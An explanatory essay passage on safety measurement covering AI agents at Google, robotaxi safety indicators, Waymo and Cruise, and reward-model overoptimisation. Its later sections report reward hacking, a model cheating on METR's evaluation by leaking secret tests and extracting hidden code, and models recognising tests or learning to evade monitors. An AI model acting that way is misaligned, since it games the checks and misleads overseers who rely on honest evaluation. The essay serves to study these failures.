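*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), published by the computing association USENIX, explains that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but that Google's products now have "losses that must never occur—error budgets of zero". For these, Google has adopted a framework by Nancy Leveson of MIT, in which analysts study how the parts of a system interact and look for dangerous combinations in advance. This shifts the work from counting failures to arguing that certain failures can't happen, which is closer to a safety case.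 Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on the approach.

### Service levels for AI behaviour

Google now lets AI agents repair its live systems. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a risk check before each action, based partly on how much error budget the service has left. To prevent disasters, Google relies on other safeguards rather than the budget. Agents can act only through tools that should be incapable of taking down Google's systems on their own, and engineers have a "Red Button" that halts every agent at once. An agent needs human approval at first and gains independence by matching repairs that human experts have verified. The paper gives no service level for the agents' behaviour and no success rate at which they are given more independence.

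A sample incident plan from CallSphere, which sells AI voice agents, sets a separate limit for severe harm. An agent that completes too few tasks has missed its service level objective, which is a second-tier incident. Harmful or unsafe output is a top-tier incident whatever the month's average, and staff must respond within five minutes and disable the agent immediately. This keeps the two kinds of failure from being treated as interchangeable, but it only limits the damage after the first harmful answer, and only if somebody notices it.

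Safety failures are hard to detect, according to two members of Google's Gemini safety team on The Prodcast's *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*. Ferreira calls the definition of safety "very squishy", which makes it difficult to say what a good event is, and Barnes says user feedback gives a very partial view of what people experience. Engineers can quickly block the exact wording of a harmful request, but a more general fix takes hours to train and hours more to deploy, and some take weeks. Freezing new releases would not help in the meantime, because people are already using the faulty model. Barnes suggests keeping a few test queries aimed at the worst possible failures and running them every time. A company could refuse to release a model that fails any of them, and keep its error budget for milder faults.

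## Autonomous vehicles: indicators tied to the claims of a safety case

An error budget is a poor fit for a driverless car, because a month of smooth trips does not make up for killing a pedestrian. Under UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, developers instead attach indicators to the claims of a safety case. Britain is basing its licensing system on the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver, which it has so far declined to quantify. In the United States, the robotaxi company Waymo publishes crash rates far below those of human drivers, though critics dispute how much the comparison proves.

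### SPIs and ordinary performance figures

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines a safety performance indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, used to test a claim in a safety case. The quantity may concern the car on the road, such as incidents per million kilometres, or the work that supports it, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to find out why.

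A metric that has no threshold or tests no claim is an ordinary key performance indicator. Koopman and Kane's example is how smoothly a car takes corners. Passengers care about this, but it may have nothing to do with crashes. If the developer argued in its safety case that jerky steering is a sign of poor control, and set a limit on it, the same metric would be a safety performance indicator (SPI).

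*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a violated SPI shows that its claim is false, but a claim can also be false when its SPI is not violated. The paper adds that UL 4600 does not accept a set of indicators that only count past harm. The standard also requires developers to record which version of the system produced each result, which matters for a car whose software changes every few weeks.

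### Testing the claim that a car avoids pedestrians

UL 4600 leaves it largely to the developer to define "safe" and argue for it, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer claims that its robotaxis avoid pedestrians on city streets. It supports this with three smaller claims, and gives each claim at least one indicator:

| Claim | Indicator | Violated if | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
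| The car avoids pedestrians | collisions with pedestrians in 100 million km | more than 3 | lagging |
| It detects them in time | share of pedestrians 40 metres away whom the camera misses | more than 2% | leading |
| It detects them in time | share whom the camera and the laser scanner both miss | more than 1 in 50,000 | leading |
| It leaves them enough room | passes within 1 metre at over 10 mph, per million km | more than 5 | leading |
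| It brakes in time if they step out | share of emergency stops that begin over half a second after detection | more than 1 in 1,000 | leading |

The camera's threshold comes from the argument. The developer needs the car to miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 50,000 at that distance, and the laser scanner misses 1 in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the camera can miss

(1 ÷ 50,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 in 50, or 2%.

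A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians is therefore good enough. But in a car whose scanner misses 1 pedestrian in 100, the limit for the camera would be 0.2%, so a 1% miss rate would violate it. This is why Koopman and Kane say that a miss rate on its own is not an SPI.

The threshold for collisions has to allow for chance. Suppose the safety case allows one collision per 100 million km, a figure that Koopman and Kane use for an unspecified type of incident. A single collision does not disprove the claim, because the claim allows for one. A fleet whose true rate is exactly the claimed rate will have two or more collisions in 100 million km about 26% of the time, but four or more only about 2% of the time. Responding only at the fourth collision avoids most false alarms, but it delays the response if the cars are worse than claimed.

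Suppose that in a wet December the camera misses 1.5% of pedestrians and the scanner still misses 1 in 1,000. If the two failed independently, both would miss about 1 pedestrian in 67,000. Engineers search the logs for people whom the car first detected at 15 metres, although they had been in plain view at 40, and find that both sensors missed 1 in 10,000 pedestrians. Each sensor stayed within its own limit, so the faulty part of the argument is the assumption of independence, which probably fails because heavy rain impairs both sensors at once.

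Ratiu and colleagues divide the response to a violation into changes to operations, to the system and to the safety case. The developer can change operations the same day, by slowing the cars or keeping them off the road in heavy rain. Retraining the detection software takes longer. The developer also has to add an indicator for rain and correct the safety case's argument, perhaps by replacing the assumption of independence with separate miss rates for wet and dry weather.

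Correcting the argument is legitimate but open to abuse, because rewriting a claim is easier than fixing a car. The developer could respond to the December figures by declaring 1 in 10,000 acceptable. An SPI that can halt a profitable service is also partly a target, like the drill threshold in the swimming pool example. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to review any change that loosens a threshold.

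### The argument for trusting the indicators

A developer who relies on SPIs is also claiming that the indicators will reveal a faulty safety case before anyone gets hurt. Ratiu and colleagues, three of whom work at Volkswagen companies, set this out as a separate argument with three parts: the developer has chosen enough of the right indicators, collects and analyses violations in time, and responds well enough to prevent losses.

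They then list eleven ways the parts could fail. A safety case for a car is so large that developers can attach indicators to only some of its claims. Nobody can guarantee in advance that a leading indicator will predict harm, or that it will leave engineers enough time to act. Engineers may also take too long to find the cause of a violation.

Their remedy is to monitor the indicators themselves, using what they call meta-SPIs. One records any loss that occurs without a prior violation lower in the safety case. In the pedestrian example, it would record a robotaxi hitting someone while every leading indicator was within its limit. This helps improve the indicators, but only after someone has been hit. Another records violations of a high-level claim with no violation below it, and can give warning before a serious injury if some of the high-level indicators count milder events.

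### Revising a risk estimate from measurements

A violated SPI shows that a claim is false, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, estimate the increase in risk by feeding measurements back into the original risk assessment. Their concern is practical drift, in which people relax one safeguard after another to get more out of a system, nothing bad happens, and the risk rises unnoticed.

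Their example, with illustrative numbers, is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway by using a neural network to follow the centreline. If the markings are hard to see, a backup is supposed to disengage the network. The backup worked in 24 of 32 tests, so its estimated reliability is 24 ÷ 32 = 75%. The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the backup acts, in order to fit in more flights. Denney and Pai count failures against the original requirement, so relaxing the rule does not improve the score. In ten taxi runs, the backup fails four times. Adding the new results to the old gives

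(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 71.4%.

Formally, this is Bayes' rule applied to a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. They update the chance of obscured markings in the same way, and then recalculate the risk of leaving the side of the runway:

| | Before operation | After ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the backup | 75% | 71.4% |
| Chance that markings are obscured | 5% | 6.7% |
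| Chance of leaving the side of the runway | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 |

The risk has risen by 49% but stays in the broad category "low", so a regulator who looked only at categories would see no change. If the operator also delays the emergency brakes, the risk reaches about 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original figure and above the approved level, even if no aircraft has yet left a runway.

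The estimate depends on what counts as a success. Denney and Pai credit the backup with six successes, but when they update the chance of obscured markings, they assume that the markings were obscured in only four of the ten runs. If the other six runs never called on the backup, it failed every time it was needed, and its estimated reliability is 24 ÷ 36, or 67%. Runs that don't call on the backup provide no evidence that it works, just as driving down an empty street provides no evidence that a car can avoid pedestrians.

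Small samples also make thresholds unreliable. Denney and Pai set a deliberately cautious limit of two failures in ten runs, but a backup exactly as reliable as it was in testing would exceed that limit 47% of the time.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers how self-driving vehicles are authorised and then monitored. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The transport secretary must consider the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must report every year on how well authorised vehicles are performing.

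The statement is still a draft. The Department for Transport published it in *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) and gave people until 9 September to comment (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). Officials will now analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final version, according to the trade association techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The government wants the whole system in place in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*.

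A careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. When an earlier government consulted on using this standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some of them because they wanted a higher standard. The Department for Transport replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that a draft United Nations regulation already uses "competent and careful". The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

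The draft describes behaviour in ten principles, none of which contains a number. A self-driving vehicle should, for example, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and take particular care around the people most at risk in a collision. The department considered a target such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it for several reasons. British trials are too small to produce statistically meaningful results soon. Risk differs between types of road, and police collision records are unreliable in some areas. Collision figures also arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle.

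These are good reasons not to make a collision rate a condition of authorisation, but weaker reasons to leave a threshold out of the yearly monitoring, where late figures are unavoidable and a fleet much worse than human drivers would stand out quickly. The department also assumes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers, which an SPI could test. Clinch and Chamberlayne, writing for the law firm Stewarts in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, make the related criticism that the draft does not expressly address data collection or monitoring. The department says it will develop the monitoring separately.

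### Several measures instead of one

In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a Transport Research Laboratory report for the Department for Transport, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) had already advised the government that a single measure based on collision statistics is not enough for monitoring safety. Serious collisions are rare, and developers update the software too often to gather enough collision data on each version. A single rate can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another, such as from people in cars to pedestrians.

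They recommend three lagging indicators: collisions by severity, injuries to passengers, and other realised hazards such as fires. They also assess many leading indicators, including harsh acceleration, traffic offences, failures to detect objects, and time to collision (how soon the car would hit something if neither changed course). Events like these are frequent enough to analyse within months.

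Nobody yet knows how well the leading indicators predict injuries to people around automated cars. Hard braking may mean that a car noticed a child late, or that it reacted well when a child ran out. Comparable figures for human drivers are scarce, since few people have equipment that records how often they nearly hit someone. For now, any threshold for near misses is partly a guess. Perren and colleagues therefore want regulators to collect data on both leading indicators and collisions from the start, and to use the collision data to find out which indicators are worth keeping.

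### How many miles would be enough

Perren and colleagues repeat a calculation from 2016 by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the number of death-free miles needed to show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse is

3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take over 12 years. Perren and colleagues estimate that British urban roads, where deaths are rarer, would require about 612 million miles, or almost 35 years for 100 vehicles at 20 mph.

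The test is also harsh on good fleets. If driverless cars had exactly half the human death rate, they would still be likely to have a death within 275 million miles, and would get through without one only 22% of the time. Each death raises the mileage required:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
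| 5 | 964 million |

Measuring the death rate precisely takes far longer. Estimating it to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the American rate. Evidence of a problem can appear much sooner. If a fleet were as safe as human drivers, it would have only a 2.5% chance of four or more deaths in its first 100 million miles, so four deaths would be a strong sign that something was wrong.

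These figures also depend on the cars staying the same throughout, so a developer that updates its software every month has to argue that miles driven on earlier versions still count as evidence.

### Waymo's crash comparisons

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five American urban areas. That is close to 275 million, but Waymo does not report deaths separately because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. It compares its less severe crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows follow from its published differences and percentages:

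| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| an airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| an injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance alone can't explain the gap. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

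The human figures come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction when comparing serious crashes.

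Waymo chose the methods, but it publishes the data and has described earlier versions in peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, has also done its own study. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS president David Harkey warned that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

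One objection is that the average driver is the wrong comparison. Under the British draft, the human data should come from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo can't make that comparison with crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles people drive that way. But if such drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average, the expected number would be 29, and Waymo's three serious crashes would still be about 90% fewer.

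The objection that the results apply only to the conditions in which the cars have driven is harder to answer. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its cities get little snow. Analysts are concerned that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recently recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. An accident rate that is good overall can also be bad in particular conditions. Gizmodo describes a study which found that automated vehicles had fewer accidents than human drivers overall but 5.25 times as many at dawn and dusk.

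Philip Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that nobody has enough data on deaths yet and that Waymo will need a billion miles. This fits the calculation above, in which a fleet with about half the human death rate would need to drive roughly that distance to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

Before releasing new software, Waymo judges in its safety case whether its cars are safe enough. It later checks that judgement by comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers, but does not present the comparison as proof. The crash rates are good evidence that the cars have so far been safer than average drivers on the streets they use, but the data combine many versions of the software and would be slow to reveal a fault in the newest one.

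### The Cruise collision and harms that crash rates miss

In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that the robotaxi braked hard but hit the pedestrian and stopped. The robotaxi then lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging them underneath.

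This event adds one injury collision to a crash rate, as it would have if the robotaxi had stayed where it stopped. The dragging might move the crash into a more serious category, but the total would not show that the car had made a second decision that no attentive driver would make. Cruise tried to portray the event as an unforeseeable freak accident. Koopman and Widen respond that a vehicle should not move until it has located the person it just hit.

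The invented safety case for pedestrians would also have missed this. It covers detecting people, giving them room and braking for them, but has no claim about what the car does after hitting someone, so no indicator covers that behaviour, however good the thresholds for the other claims are. With such a claim, a developer could have tested the behaviour on a track with a dummy, set the limit at zero and grounded the fleet after the first violation. Ratiu and colleagues' meta-SPI would expose the gap, but only after the injury.

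Robotaxis can cause harm without crashing. Koopman and Widen cite 74 reports from San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. A robotaxi that cannot determine how to proceed may stop where it is, which lowers its own risk of a collision but can block a fire engine. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured a person, but an injury caused by delaying an ambulance would not appear in the robotaxi's crash record. Eleven of the 74 incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district, so a citywide average would also hide where the risk fell.

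The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answers a similar criticism from the writer David Zipper, that self-driving cars make mistakes a person would not, such as driving into floodwater. It responds with the question of how often this happens compared with the dangerous things that only people do. That is a fair response for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, since avoiding many ordinary crashes may matter more than a rare strange mistake. But it does not help an engineer find and fix the mistake, which still needs fixing even if the crash rate is low.

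According to Koopman and Widen, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order recalls, has historically looked for specific defects and patterns of harm instead of comparing a vehicle's overall risk with that of human drivers. It now also plans to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars, with tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that he wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. Published tests could provide that certainty, which Britain's ten principles do not, but developers would also know exactly what to train their cars to pass.

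## AI training and testing: what happens when a measure is optimised

Training an AI model on a measure can produce outputs that score well only because of errors in the measure, without anyone deciding to cheat. As with the swimming pool's camera software, this happens because the training program keeps making high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. When English ambulance trusts faced an 8-minute target, by contrast, somebody had to decide to alter a record or start the clock late.

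Testing is also difficult because a capable model may find a way to pass a test without doing the task. Its score can therefore mislead even if the developer and the tester are both honest.

### A gold score that rises and then falls

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people want, and this training makes it a target.

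Measuring how far a proxy score diverges from the true goal during optimisation would require fresh human judgements at every stage, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treating its scores as the true goal. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on most of the labels, and then optimised answers to score well on a proxy. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

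The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which a chatbot writes n answers to a question and a program picks the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. To put this on a scale, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers differ, as a distribution, from what the chatbot would normally write. For best-of-n it is

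KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

and d is its square root. The average gold score of the selected answers, compared with unselected ones, closely follows

R(d) = d(a − b·d).

Here a is the initial rate at which the gold score rises, and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. R is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the peak is at d = a/(2b) = 5, where R is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. At d = a/b = 10, R is back to zero, and beyond that point the selected answers are worse than ones picked at random.

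These round numbers are only an illustration, because reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers to each question. With a poorer proxy, for which b is 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or about 150 answers:

| Answers per question | d | Gain if b = 0.1 | Gain if b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
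| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on 60,000 and found that it predicted the new results well. Reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot instead of selecting among its answers, produced a similar rise and fall, but followed a slightly different formula. Larger proxies and more training data helped. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

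The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because it used a gold model in place of a person. This leaves out any gap between the answers people mark as better and what they really want. The gold and proxy models also shared a design, so their errors may have been more alike than those of a proxy and a human judge.

### Later experiments

The 2022 work found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion in 2022, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only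 41%.

Their theory also suggests how hard to optimise. The achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of either the KL divergence or log M, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds about log M, further optimisation gains nothing more from the data and may start to do harm. The square-root form is less certain than the diminishing returns, because log M itself fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost as well. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule on human preferences.

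The true score often rises and then falls under optimisation, but not always. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions the true score under best-of-n has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods, which is a stronger claim than Khalaf and colleagues prove. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Such a proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the top one does no harm.

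The effect also occurs in robots, though less dramatically. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a simulated robot arm consider several possible movements at each step. A checking program predicted the result of each movement and chose the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately put errors into the checker, for example by shifting the predicted positions of objects by about 10 centimetres. Over 60 tasks, they compared one candidate movement with 75:

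| | One candidate | 75, faulty checker | 75, perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Runs with a safety violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

The faulty checker produced about half of the possible increase in safe completion, but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. On one group of tasks performed near simulated people, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. The researchers picked that group because it showed the effect, and with 50 runs at each setting, the drop could be due to chance.

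Their count of missed dangers is better evidence. They took a set of saved decisions and applied a rule that accepted only movements the checker predicted to be safe. The rule still selected an unsafe movement 95 times when it had five candidates to choose from, and 161 times when it had 75. A wider search finds more movements that look safe and score well but are dangerous, and a filter that relies on the same faulty predictions cannot remove them.

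### Why the largest errors matter most

Strong optimisation selects answers with extreme scores, so its effect depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors (the tail of the error distribution).

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, worth 1 point, and half are bad, worth 0. The proxy's score is the true value plus a random error, and a program keeps only answers that score above a cut-off. This is the share of kept answers that are good, for three kinds of error:

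| Cut-off | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 73% | 63% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 73% | 54% |

The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential ones have a mean of 1, and the power-law ones exceed any x of 1 or more with probability 1/x³. To pass a cut-off of 4, a bad answer needs an error above 4, while a good answer needs one above only 3. Normal errors above 3 are 43 times as common as those above 4, so nearly all the answers that pass are good. With exponential errors the ratio is 2.7 at every cut-off, so raising the cut-off further doesn't increase the share of passing answers that are good. With power-law errors the ratio shrinks towards 1 as the cut-off rises. At a cut-off of 20, a huge error is almost the only way to pass, and good and bad answers are about equally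 likely to have one.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves similar results for goals that vary continuously. If the errors and the goal are both normally distributed, the goal keeps improving, but each further gain takes more selection than the last. If the goal has an upper limit, it levels off when the errors are exponential. When the errors follow a power law, it rises and then falls back to what random choice would give.

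Optimising a proxy can give a worse outcome than random choice if the proxy's errors depend on the goal. A proxy might overrate confident falsehoods far more than it overrates dull but accurate answers. The same paper constructs a case in which the errors are most extreme for the worst outcomes, and the goal then falls without limit. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find that dependence is less of a problem when the goal and the error are both normally distributed. Optimising the proxy then still improves the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the error. In their heavy-tailed example, where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, optimisation drives the goal to its minimum.

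Developers commonly penalise KL divergence during training to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this may not help if the errors have a heavy tail. Suppose a chatbot's proxy scores follow the power law above, with an average of 1.5, and it then starts giving an answer that scores above 1,000 in one case out of 100. Its average score rises to about 16.5, but the KL divergence is only 0.15, less than picking the better of two answers would produce. The penalty is therefore small, and the answers may be no better than before.

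Kwa and colleagues then examined two openly available reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. This makes extreme errors less of a concern, but it doesn't ensure that optimisation will keep helping. Their guarantee for light tails also requires the errors to be independent of the true value, and they doubt that this holds in practice. The gold-model experiments also give reason to doubt it, because the gold score would have kept rising if the errors had been independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, which is the extremal failure described earlier.

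### Three results from one test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so a horizon of 11 hours describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs.

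GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on what METR did with such attempts:

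| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how the results can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person two days. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester discards the five cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is below two days under the first rule and above two days under the other two.

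METR considers none of its three results robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and puts the result far beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. All three results also depend on METR having detected the cheating, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often the model cheats. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a person in bare feet and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

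METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion is reasonable, but the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A binding threshold would have been hard to apply. If a rule had required action at 40 hours, the model would have been below the threshold under one scoring method and above it under the other two.

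### Models that recognise tests

METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol and reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that can tell it is being tested may look for the scoring program, as this one did. It may also behave better than it would in ordinary use, like the imaginary lifeguards whose shift leader warned them before each drill.

Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1% of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always obeys the rule in those. Testers will see violations in only 0.1% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be a tenth of the true rate.

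METR's observation is not evidence of an error of that size, because it gives no rate of recognition and a model that notices a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. To show that a model does, researchers have to compare how it behaves when it has reason to think someone is watching with how it behaves when it does not. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that claims about test recognition need stated conditions, a denominator and a scoring procedure. They also warn against treating individual cases of gaming as estimates of how common gaming is.

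Training a model against a monitoring signal can make that signal less informative. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR says it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. European air traffic regulators face a similar ambiguity when reported incidents fall.

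### Remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is to hold a measure out of the optimisation and use it only to check the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends doing this with human judgements, alongside safety tests and prompts designed to make the model fail. The 2022 experiments support this advice, because the proxy score improved steadily and only the gold model revealed the decline.

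A held-out measure can lose its value in several ways. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get hold of hidden tests, so secrecy alone is weak protection against a capable model. Published test questions can also end up in training data. Ulurmak and Kurban mention LiveBench, a benchmark that limits this by drawing new questions from recent sources. A developer can also turn the measure into a mild target by using it to choose between versions. If ten versions of a model are equally good and the noise in their scores is normal and independent, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. A final check should therefore use tests that were not used to make the choice.

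Another approach is to combine several measures, so that an answer cannot score well by exploiting a flaw in just one. As with the robotaxi's camera and laser scanner, this depends on the measures failing independently, which is unlikely for reward models trained on the same data. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation, but in the words of one study's title, they "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. Majka and El-Mhamdi think it is important to find a good way to combine proxies, but leave this to future work.

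In the robot experiments, Khattar and colleagues adjusted the balance between safety and progress for each type of checker error, with mixed results. For one type, in the tasks near people with 75 candidates, safe completion rose from 70% to 86% and violations fell from 18% to 4%. Across all the tasks held out from the adjustment, however, results for that type improved little, and for another type both safe completion and violations got worse.

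Developers can also limit the optimisation itself. In the 2022 experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping early. It prevented some of the decline in the gold score but did not improve the score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Developers can also stop at intervals to train a new reward model on fresh feedback. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, k rounds of reinforcement learning done this way raise the final gold score by b·d·ln k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

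One variant of best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, so an answer that the proxy badly overrates is no longer certain to be chosen. With 75 candidates and a checker that modelled the robot arm's motion inaccurately, this raised safe completion by about four percentage points compared with always taking the top score, and reduced violations by more than two. It helped less when the errors were in the objects' positions, and no single setting worked best for every type of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts points from answers unlike the reward model's usual inputs. In its experiments, performance kept improving as the number of candidates grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it rose and fell. Such a penalty may also reject good answers that are unusual.

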